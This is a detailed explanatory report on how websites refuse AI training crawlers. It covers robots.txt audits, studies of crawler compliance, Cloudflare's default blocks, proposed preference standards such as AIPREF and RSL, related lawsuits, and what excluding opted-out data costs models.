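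In the Getty case, Stability trained its model outside the UK, where the law has no mining exception for commercial training. It used Amazon's cloud computers in the US, where Getty has also sued it. The training images came from a dataset assembled by LAION, the German nonprofit in the Kneschke case. Work on the model was therefore spread over at least three countries. This does not show that anyone chose them for their copyright rules, although the case is sometimes cited as an example of a company avoiding strict law.

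Companies raise the possibility of leaving the country when they lobby. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that American developers would lose the AI race to China if they could not rely on fair use. OpenAI has billions of dollars at stake, and its prediction is more about Chinese competitors than about American companies leaving.

Moving training to Japan could still become more attractive if US appeals courts reject fair use for general models. A developer could then save a great deal of money by training there, and it could rent computers in Japan without moving its staff. It would have to make all its training copies in Japan, because bringing the dataset back to California would mean copying it again under US law. Bringing back the finished model would be safer, unless a court found that the model itself contained copies.

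## How much of the web is now closed to AI crawlers?

About a tenth of the million most visited websites disallowed OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025, as did a quarter of the thousand most visited. Small sites do so much less often. Estimates of how much training text comes from sites with such restrictions range from about 5% to more than 25%, depending on which text researchers count. Nobody has measured the whole web, and most counts cover only robots.txt.

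### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* is still the most detailed study, an audit of 14,000 web domains from the text collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Longpre and colleagues took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each collection, about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates. To cover ordinary sites, they drew another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three collections.

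They then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They graded each site's robots.txt restrictions on a seven-step scale, from no file to a ban on the entire site. A domain counted as restricted if it closed the entire site to at least one crawler from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify whether the terms of service prohibited crawling, AI use, both or neither, and refined their instructions until its labels matched human labels at least 85% of the time on average.

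The share of tokens from sites with a full robots.txt ban rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024, depending on the collection. Among the critical domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, with about 28% for C4. Terms of service restricted much more text, as the figures for April 2024 show:

| What they counted | Restricted by robots.txt | Restricted by terms |
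|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen sites | 3.4% of sites | 15.7% of sites |
| The 2,000 largest sites in each collection | 26.5% of sites | 51.2% of sites |
| All text in C4 | About 5% of tokens | About 45% of tokens |

The robots.txt figures differ because large sites restrict crawlers far more often than small ones. If one newspaper supplies 30% of a collection's text and blocks crawlers, while the other 99 sites are small blogs that allow them, 1% of the sites are restricted but 30% of the text is. C4 gets most of its text from small sites, so the figure for all its text is close to the figure for a random sample of sites.

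The 45% figure for terms of service is high partly because many websites banned automated copying before anyone was worried about AI. Terms-of-service restrictions on crawling grew by between 26% and 53% in the year to April 2024, so most of them were already in place a year earlier. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The 45% figure is also much less certain than the robots.txt figures, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

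None of these figures measures the share of the web that is closed to AI. The token figures leave out newer sites and any text the filters removed; C4, for example, contains only pages from April 2019. The random sample covers only domains that appear in all three collections, which probably favours better-known sites. A site that bans only OpenAI still counts as restricted.

### Conflicting and uneven refusals

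Most of the C4 text restricted by terms of service comes from sites whose robots.txt leaves at least part of the site open to every crawler in the audit. Longpre and colleagues also report mismatches among C4's largest domains, giving figures of 35.1% for sites that forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt file and 20.3% for sites with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. These cannot be shares of the whole sample, because almost every site in it had both documents by 2024. Longpre and colleagues do not explain in their discussion what the percentages are shares of, so the figures are better evidence that mismatches exist than of how common they are.

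Sites whose terms allow non-commercial use often have a robots.txt file that bans some or all crawlers completely. This also keeps out academic researchers, whom some owners probably did not mean to exclude.

Sites refused OpenAI far more often than its competitors. In April 2024, domains closed to OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sites. The figure was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler, 4.1% for Meta and only 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Much of the text that the audit counts as restricted was therefore still open to some AI companies. Longpre told 404 Media, in *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, that site owners cannot go through hundreds or thousands of crawlers to decide which to block, so they overlook less famous companies.

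### Counts since 2024

Later researchers have mostly counted websites, which only requires reading their robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million sites that Chrome users visit most. StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) took its sites from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, as did HasData and Thunderbit, which both sell web-scraping tools. Zyte, another scraping company, surveyed 11,100 popular landing pages, according to Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

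Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), they sampled software and finance startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator.

| Source | Date | Sites | Block GPTBot | Block any AI crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited | 10.6% | – |
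| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Thousand most visited | 25.2% | – |
| StackFox | February 2026 | 7,636 popular sites | 17% | – |
| HasData | 2026 | 10,000 most popular | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| Thunderbit | 2026 | 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular | – | 20.3% |
| Andrews | 2026 | 11,100 popular pages | 8.4% (by name) | 12.7% (by name) |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups | 1.9% | 3.2% (training crawlers only) |

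The table cannot show whether blocking rose or fell between 2025 and 2026, because each count covers different sites. StackFox reported a rise from 15% to 17% between January and February 2026, but it had changed its sample.

The method affects the result almost as much as the choice of sites. HasData and Thunderbit started from the same ranking, yet Thunderbit's figure is twice as high. Part of the gap may be because Thunderbit left out every site whose robots.txt it could not read. If it had divided by all 10,000 sites, its figure would have been about 15%.

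Zyte's headline figure, that 39.9% of sites are closed to AI, is less reliable. Andrews gets it by adding the 12.7% of sites that name an AI crawler to another 27.2% that supposedly ban all crawlers. But another page from Zyte's study puts the share of sites with a blanket ban at 1.4%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found only 4.0% of the top million sites closed to Google's search crawler, and Mehri and colleagues found no blanket bans at all. Few popular sites would want to disappear from search engines. The 27.2% may be so high because it includes sites that close only a few folders to everyone, such as /search/.

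#### Naming a crawler is not the same as blocking it

Some surveys count the sites that mention an AI crawler in their robots.txt files, which can be far more than the number that block it. In Mehri and colleagues' sample, 98 startups named GPTBot but only 11 blocked it. According to TechnologyChecker, a Cloudflare snapshot of 4,242 robots.txt files on September 28, 2026 had 1.6 rules against GPTBot for every rule allowing it. The 13% of sites that had rules for named AI crawlers in the much larger September 2026 sample therefore probably includes many that allow them.

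Counting the sites that name GPTBot can also miss refusals, because a ban on all crawlers covers GPTBot without mentioning it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the thousand most popular sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. Two months later, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a larger share of sites blocked it.

#### What robots.txt counts miss

*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, recommends thirteen opt-out methods to publishers. One is blocking crawlers with a firewall, which surveys of robots.txt cannot detect. Seven of the startups' sites refused Mehri and colleagues' request for robots.txt, possibly because of a firewall. The researchers counted those sites as open, as the robots.txt standard requires. Some sites may also respond differently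 in different countries, so Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, requested each site's robots.txt from seven regions.

#### News sites

News sites block AI crawlers much more often than other sites do. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 outlets blocked GPTBot in 2025, and HasData found that 50.5% of the publishers it checked did so in 2026. The three lists contain different outlets, so these figures are not a trend over time.

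#### Counting by traffic

Traffic figures can make the web look more open even when more sites are blocking AI crawlers. In July 2025, Cloudflare reported that GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, had visited 29% of the websites Cloudflare protects, down from 35% a year earlier, and that more customers were blocking it. But GPTBot's share of all AI crawling rose from 5% to 30% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot*. OpenAI was visiting a smaller share of sites but making many more requests. The drop in sites visited does not measure refusals alone, because it also depends on where OpenAI sends its crawler.

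### Did the 2024 forecast come true?

Restrictions have kept growing, as Longpre and colleagues predicted, but nobody appears to have repeated their audit to measure by how much. Extrapolating from past trends and seasonal patterns, they forecast that by April 2025 the share of all tokens fully restricted by robots.txt would rise by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the share of tokens from the critical domains by 7 to 11 points. Added to the 2024 figures, these increases would bring the totals to roughly 7% to 11% of all tokens and 27% to 44% of tokens from the critical domains. They also expected the share of all tokens restricted by terms of service to rise by 6 to 10 points.

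The closest measurement by token comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who studied FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages chosen for their educational quality. They sampled pages from popular domains and checked whether each page's site still let Common Crawl copy it. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025.

This figure falls between the two forecasts, which is plausible for a sample of popular domains that was not limited to the largest. But it covers only one crawler, draws on a different collection, and measures individual pages instead of whole sites, so it supports the direction of the forecast much better than the exact numbers.

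Evidence from websites also points to continued growth in restrictions on AI crawlers, but probably at a slower pace. Using robots.txt files in Common Crawl's archives, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that blocking of GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced it in summer 2023, while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed flat through 2025, so sites were not simply becoming more hostile to all crawlers. According to a summary by Mehri and colleagues, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an initial surge in rules for AI crawlers and then slower growth. A forecast based mainly on the surge could easily be too high.

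### Why sites block AI crawlers

Restrictions on AI crawlers first rose sharply after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended in 2023, which gave site owners specific names to block. Most of the sites that imposed full bans had already restricted crawlers in some way, such as by closing off folders, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Many publishers block crawlers because they want to be paid. When Cloudflare announced its default block in 2025, it quoted Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, who welcomed the fact that AI companies could no longer "take anything they want for free". Some publishers let a company in once it has paid. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of other AI companies, which they attribute to licensing deals.

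Site owners also consider whether a crawler will send them readers. In Zyte's count, rules against OpenAI's search crawler outnumbered rules allowing it by two to one, compared with five to one for GPTBot and twelve to one for Common Crawl's crawler. Of the 18 startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample that blocked a training crawler, 15 blocked no AI search crawlers.

Another reason to block crawlers is the cost of serving so many requests. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting material for AI. Bots made 35% of its page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they often request obscure pages that its servers have not cached. Wikipedia's text and most of Wikimedia's images are under open licences, so the foundation's complaint was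 mainly about cost rather than permission.

AI training's share of total web traffic is harder to estimate. TechnologyChecker puts bots at 30.6% of web traffic, while DeepLearning.AI's *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* (2026) cites a Cloudflare figure of 57.5% of requests. Both figures include search engine crawlers and many other bots.

### Cloudflare's default block

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' websites. The change was large because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, according to the company's *Your site, your rules* (2026). It also reversed the robots.txt default, since a new customer's site is now closed to AI crawlers unless the owner lets them in.

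Cloudflare now divides AI traffic into search crawlers, agents that act for a user in real time, and training crawlers. Since September 15, 2026, it has by default blocked agents and training crawlers on pages of new domains that display ads, but allowed search crawlers, according to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026). Customers can instead choose to allow any of the three groups or block it everywhere.

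DeepLearning.AI reports that Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot collect pages for both search and training, so blocking training could have removed a site from search results. On the day the new default took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Google, Microsoft and Apple to let sites stay in search while refusing training.

Some large publishers go further than Cloudflare's default. Reuters and Time now block all AI bots except those they have approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026). This lets them refuse new crawlers without knowing their names.

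Cloudflare's effect on the robots.txt counts is unclear. When it blocks crawlers at the network level, the block doesn't appear in the site's robots.txt. Cloudflare also offers to manage that file for a site, and the text it published in July 2026 includes both "ai-train=no", which signals that training is not allowed, and "Allow: /". A survey that looks only for Disallow rules would count such a site as open unless the file also banned crawlers by name. Mehri and colleagues found markers of Cloudflare's managed service in only one of the startups' 496 files.

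That may change quickly. In August 2026, Cloudflare introduced a tool that rewrites robots.txt to match a customer's settings, and ad-funded domains now refuse training by default, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026). Future counts could therefore include many more refusals from owners who never made a decision about AI. In the EU, a developer might argue that Cloudflare's default rule is not the express opt-out that the law requires from the rights holder.

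The shared opt-out entry that AI companies backed in October 2026 could cause surveys of blocked crawlers to undercount the sites that restrict AI use of their content. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* (2026) explains that the entry governs how companies use content, not whether their crawlers may visit. If a site replaced its ban on GPTBot with the new entry, a survey would record it as having opened up.

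## Do refusals keep data out of models?

Refusals keep some new material out of some models, but they do little about text that is already circulating. In tests in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers stayed out of sites that were fully closed to them, while ByteDance's did not. Programs that open pages for a chatbot's users often ignore a site's rules. Developers can also get refused text from older copies, reposts and other people's datasets. Almost all the evidence concerns crawlers' visits, because outsiders can rarely see which pages a developer trains on.

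### Do training crawlers obey robots.txt?

Many owners who want to refuse AI training never say so. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. About 75% wanted to keep AI crawlers out when given the choice. Squarespace offers a one-click option to block AI crawlers, but only 17% of 293 artists with Squarespace sites had turned it on.

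Liu and colleagues built two websites to test which crawlers obey bans. One banned every crawler with a general rule, and the other banned AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven obeyed.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested four versions of the robots.txt file on a busy Duke University website, changing the file every two weeks. The first version allowed crawlers almost everywhere, the second asked them to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third barred them from everything except one folder, and the last barred them from the whole site. The university exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot, from the last two versions. Under the full ban, the researchers measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that were for robots.txt, the only file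 it was still allowed to open.

| Crawler | Purpose | Compliance with Duke's full ban | Obeyed Liu and colleagues' sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 3% | No |
| Amazonbot | AI search | 100% | Yes |
| Applebot | AI search | 4% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot | AI search | 20% | Did not visit |
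| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Users' questions | 100% | Yes, when the researchers prompted it |

The two studies have different results for Applebot, probably because of how Duke wrote its file. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot on sites that name Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's file allowed Googlebot by name, so the university may have allowed Applebot unintentionally. Applebot was one of the two busiest crawlers in the Duke study, which helps explain why AI search crawlers as a group complied only 35% of the time.

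GPTBot complied much less with Duke's partial ban, which left one folder open, than with the full ban. Only about 30% of its requests complied with the partial ban, compared with all of ClaudeBot's. GPTBot may have been using an outdated copy of robots.txt. Average compliance across bots was slightly higher under the partial ban (31%) than under the full one (26%). Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and AI assistants checked robots.txt again within a week, so a new refusal can take time to have any effect.

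These results mostly describe crawlers that run under their real names. Anyone can label their program Googlebot, and Kim and colleagues found 18 crawler names that sometimes appeared on unexpected networks. Such requests were rare (33 of the 9,103 labeled Googlebot, for example), but the university had already filtered out many suspected impostors. Automated browsers that were not labeled as a particular company's crawler complied with the full ban only 1% of the time.

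### Programs that fetch pages for users

ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, obeyed robots.txt in both studies' main tests. OpenAI then removed the promise to do so from its documentation in December 2025, and later evidence suggests that the bot's behaviour changed too.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unique codes on test pages, asked AI services about the pages and checked the server logs. In tests that began between September 15 and November 10, 2026, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. The fetcher for xAI's Grok identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the tests did not show any fetcher breaking a ban. However,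 a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can follow a site's rules only if it gets them from another of the company's crawlers.

Companies that skip robots.txt argue that a person requested the page and that nobody expects a person's browser to check the file. Perplexity takes this position, and Google adopted it for its user-triggered fetchers in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The argument is weaker if a copy fetched for one person also serves others. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used pages fetched for one customer to answer another's questions. Some of the stored copies were more than a day old.

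In 2024, smaller companies' fetchers were already less likely to check robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested 23 fetchers that third parties ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, and 20 never requested the file.

TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and helps them charge AI companies, reports that the share of AI bots' requests that go against robots.txt rose from 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, according to its *State of the AI Bots* (2025), to 30% in the fourth, according to Digiday. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page, whether or not the company behind it promised to obey robots.txt. Much of the rise could therefore come from more requests made to answer users' questions, rather than from companies breaking their promises about training crawlers.

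### How refused material still reaches models

A refusal does not remove pages already copied into archives and datasets, and developers still train on crawls from a decade ago.

A developer whose crawler is refused can also use someone else's crawl, such as Common Crawl's. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, C4's largest sites refused Common Crawl access to only about half as much text as they refused OpenAI. So roughly half or more of the text refused to OpenAI was still open to Common Crawl, and OpenAI or anyone else could download it from there.

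Image datasets have the same problem. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines a scraped collection of images and captions. In one English subset, the 50 largest domains supplied about 1.1 million items. Of these, 90% came from sites that now completely ban at least one crawler, and fewer than 1% came from sites that ban them all. Some of the bans may be newer than the dataset or unrelated to AI, so the figures do not show that the collectors ignored a refusal. But a developer who downloads the collection will not learn of these bans without checking the sites again.

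A newspaper's refusal also does not keep out reposts and quotations, because its robots.txt does not apply to other websites. A developer could find exact copies by comparing them with the original, but it would need a copy of the refused article. Paraphrases are harder to detect, and copyright does not stop anyone from restating the facts.

The newest gap comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites for a user. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year from a small base, according to the security company HUMAN (reported in Fortune, 2026). Training crawlers still accounted for 67.5% of AI traffic. An agent working in a subscriber's browser may be able to read articles that a crawler could not. Liu and colleagues point out that this text could then enter training data if the AI company trains on users' conversations. Text that a publisher has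 refused to share for training can also enter it through a model's answers. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and IGN, alleges that OpenAI's models sometimes reproduce its articles and that OpenAI uses the models' outputs for further training.

### What the newer tools can express

#### AIPREF

The Internet Engineering Task Force's AI Preferences group, known as AIPREF, wants to give websites a standard way to allow or refuse particular uses. The August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has only two categories, training and search. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of chatbots' training data would write:

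```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The training category covers only models that generate content. If the newspaper allows search, a search engine may also train models on its articles, as long as it uses those models only for search. Neither category covers a chatbot that opens an article to answer a question, and the search category excludes AI summaries. The newspaper cannot name a price or make an exception for universities. If two statements about the same article conflict, the refusal applies. If there is no statement, the preference is "unknown", and developers choose their own default.

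The vocabulary is this short because the IETF group could not agree on more. Its final call for approval had failed by October 2025, according to slides from its chairs, although agreement on a training preference still looked possible. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms, according to its minutes (IETF, 2026). It had aimed to finish in August 2026 (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*), but the draft of August 19 still lacked consensus. Even under a finished standard, developers could ignore the preferences unless a law or contract required otherwise.

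Cloudflare has added a field to its Content Signals for what a bot may do with a page after reading it, PPC Land reports. A site can ask bots to keep nothing, let them index and quote the page with a link, or let them summarise and reproduce it in full.

#### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies, lets a site offer terms instead of a plain refusal. A line in robots.txt points to a machine-readable file, which can require attribution or a subscription, or set a fee for each crawl or each AI answer that uses the page.

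The finished RSL specification came out in December 2025, and more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed it by then, but no major AI developer had publicly agreed to follow it at the launch. Sites can use RSL to state the price of a page, but to get money from a company that does not want to pay, they have to block its crawlers with a firewall or go to court.

#### Pay-per-crawl

Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price and withhold the page until the crawler's operator agrees to pay. This stops crawlers that don't pay, at least those that Cloudflare recognises.

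A fee per crawl fits poorly with the sharing that Chen and colleagues found, since a publisher could be paid once for a page that is used to answer hundreds of questions. In July 2026, Cloudflare began to move from charging for crawls to charging when content appears in AI results. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company is working with the AI companies You.com and Ceramic.ai on payments. Charging for appearances suits retrieval, where a service can identify the pages it opened, but not pretraining, where nobody can reliably say which of billions of pages contributed to an answer.

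#### Signed identities

A crawler can prove who runs it by signing its requests with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key that the operator publishes, so an impostor who copies the crawler's name fails the check. Cloudflare supports a version of this method called Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025.

Signatures are still far from universal, and *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) calls verifiable identity "the next problem for the agentic Web". A signature also proves only who is requesting a page, not whether they will train on it or are fetching it for another company. Cloudflare has proposed that intermediaries disclose which company they work for and how it intends to use the pages, but websites would still have to trust these disclosures.

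### Is ignoring a refusal illegal circumvention?

In the EU, a developer that ignores robots.txt can lose its copyright exception. In the US, publishers have instead tried to use section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Courts have disagreed about whether fair use excuses such circumvention, so a publisher might win a circumvention claim even if the copying itself was fair use.

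Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI broke this rule by crawling its sites despite their robots.txt files. Judge Stein, who is hearing the combined OpenAI lawsuits in New York, rejected the claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off a lawn. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Stein's conclusion that these directives are "merely requests". An access control requires a visitor to do something to get in, such as enter a password, while a crawler can ignore robots.txt and load the page.

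Ziff Davis had also asked to add allegations about what OpenAI understood robots.txt to mean, how the industry treats such files and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot. Stein (2025) refused the amendment in *Opinion & Order*. His reasoning is persuasive, since a request does not become a technical barrier just because most crawlers follow it. The ruling does not settle whether copying the articles infringed copyright, which depends on fair use.

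Reddit and Google are relying on stronger barriers. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, including Oxylabs (TollBit, 2026). Reddit alleges that they collected its users' posts from Google's search results by bypassing Google's bot defences. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, another of the three scraping companies, over the same defences.

Unlike robots.txt, these defences stop some visitors. But anyone can see Google's results for free, so the scrapers can argue that the defences control how people visit the page, not who may read it. Reddit's claim is harder still, because the barrier was Google's and Reddit's users own the copyright in most of the posts. If these claims succeed, a website could get the legal protection given to access controls by adding a bot detector to pages that are open to everyone.

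A Canadian lawsuit combines several of these complaints. On October 6, 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario. They allege that Anthropic broke their websites' terms and circumvented technological protection measures, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Karadeglija, 2026), a report by The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs. EconoTimes' *Canadian Publishers Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Use of News in Claude* (2026) explains that the suit covers both the development of Claude and its retrieval of articles to answer users' questions. The finding that Anthropic's fetcher now reads robots.txt does not resolve these allegations, which also concern contracts and other barriers.

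### What stronger barriers cost

Firewalls block crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but they also block visitors the site's owner may not have meant to exclude. When Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an automated browser, 15% of the sites blocked it even though it identified itself as ordinary Chrome, so the researchers had to leave those sites out of part of their study.

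Websites block archives more deliberately, because AI companies can use the archived copies. In August 2025, Reddit limited the Internet Archive to copying its home page after finding that AI companies had scraped Reddit posts from the archive. The limit closes one way around a refusal, but it also keeps the discussions from future historians. Research on consent, including the audit by Longpre and colleagues, depends on such archives.

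*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent and payment system, repeats the warning from Longpre and colleagues that publishers who react to commercial training crawlers also shut out archives and researchers. Robots.txt adds to this problem because it sorts crawlers by name, not by purpose, so site owners can exempt only the archives and research projects they know about.

Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7% of weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking the crawlers through robots.txt, according to PPC Land. The drop also appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just a fall in bot visits. But publishers chose when to block, so other changes they made at the time could explain some of the loss. The risk is greater for sites that block a crawler used for both search and AI, such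 as Google's.

Signed identities could reduce these harms by letting a site admit a known archive while keeping training crawlers out. But someone has to decide which archives and researchers count as known. Cloudflare may make much of that decision for the many sites that use it, through its default settings, and a graduate student with a new crawler is less likely to be recognized than Google is.

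## What is missing from permitted data, and what does it cost a model?

Removing the sites that had opted out by January 2025 cuts the text in an English web collection by about 8%. Small models trained without that text do about as well on general tests, though they may know slightly less about medicine. A developer who keeps only works in the public domain or under an open licence loses far more, including nearly all news and most writing about everyday life. Models trained only on these works do worse on practical common sense, and there is far too little of this text to train a model on the scale of the leading ones.

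### Which sites drop out?

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational English pages that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also studied. They identified these sites by checking whether each site's robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked any AI crawlers on a list that included GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, health and science. The top 50 included the BBC, The New York Times, WebMD and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Nine medical sites in the top 50 had supplied about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the ten news sites.

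The mix of topics barely changed, probably because many smaller sites on the same topics remained available. The share of news articles and pages about science and technology fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose somewhat.

Opt-outs and licences sometimes conflict. Stack Exchange and BioMed Central, a publisher of medical journals, restrict AI crawlers but publish most of their text under open licences. A developer who removes opted-out sites therefore loses Stack Exchange, while one who collects openly licensed text can use it.

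Filtering removes a larger share of English text than of text in other languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that a similar filter removed about 8% of their English tokens but only 4% of their tokens in other languages. They checked only the million English and the million non-English domains with the most text, and counted a site as open if they could not get its robots.txt file, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

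A site's hosting company can also decide whether the site drops out of the permitted data. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) identifies three companies, Shoptet, IdoSell and PixelX, that write an AI opt-out into their customers' robots.txt files unless the customer changes it. Shoptet and IdoSell host online shops, mainly in Czechia and Poland, so a training set could lose many Czech and Polish shops at once.

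Which years of text go missing depends on when a developer checks for refusals. Suppose a newspaper opted out in 2023. A developer who checks only while crawling keeps the articles it copied before then but misses the newer ones, so its news collection gradually goes out of date. If the developer also applies the refusal to old crawls, as the Apertus developers did, it removes the newspaper's articles from every year.

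### Reputable and unreliable news sites

Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread false stories. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets by hand. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap has widened since September 2023, when the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

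Many reputable publishers follow news about crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of their sites changed their rules for its crawler from partial access to a full ban.

Popularity may explain part of the difference, since bigger sites have more staff to maintain such rules. Fourteen working misinformation sites were among the web's 10,000 most popular sites, and four of them barred at least one AI crawler. That is about 29%, much higher than 9.1%, although the sample is tiny. Among less popular sites, reputable sites still barred AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites did.

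#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a list of 1,000 news sites, of which 900 are reputable and 100 are unreliable. The developer drops 60% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the unreliable ones:

- Reputable sites left: 900 × 0.40 = 360
- Unreliable sites left: 100 × 0.909 ≈ 91
- Unreliable share: 91 ÷ (360 + 91) ≈ 20%

The share of unreliable sites doubles from 10% to 20%, even though their number falls. The model would train on no more misinformation than before, but on a much smaller amount of reliable news.

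This calculation counts sites rather than tokens. The unreliable share of the text would rise more than calculated if the newspapers that refuse are larger than those that don't, and less if the biggest misinformation sites also refuse, as the small sample above suggests.

The example also assumes that the developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler. A developer who relies on Common Crawl would lose only the sites that bar CCBot, which were 48.3% of the reputable group and 3.1% of the misinformation group in May 2025. The unreliable share would then be about 17%.

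Firewalls could narrow the gap further. About a quarter of the sites in each group blocked requests labelled ClaudeBot, regardless of what their robots.txt files allowed. If both robots.txt and firewall blocks are counted, the unreliable share of what ClaudeBot can collect would be between about 12% and 20%, depending on how many sites use both.

Finally, the example leaves out copies of refused articles on other sites and quality filters, which might remove many unreliable pages. It also covers only news, a small part of most training collections. The doubling is therefore plausible for one kind of text, but nobody has measured it in an actual training set.

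### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the loss in performance from respecting opt-outs the "data compliance gap". They define it as the difference in test scores between a model trained on a full collection and one trained on the same collection without the opted-out sites. Everything else, including the models' size and design, must be the same.

They first trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection scored 42.5% on average, and the one trained without opted-out sites scored 42.8%. A third model, trained without those sites or 1,158 news publishers, which made up roughly another 4% of the tokens, scored 42.6%.

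These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the models scored close to chance on some of the tests. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing would score 20%, and all three models scored between 20% and 21%. The model trained without opted-out sites leads only because of Winogrande, a two-option test on which it scored 57.5% and the full-collection model scored 52.2%. Without Winogrande, it would be 0.3 points behind. Differences this small are probably noise.

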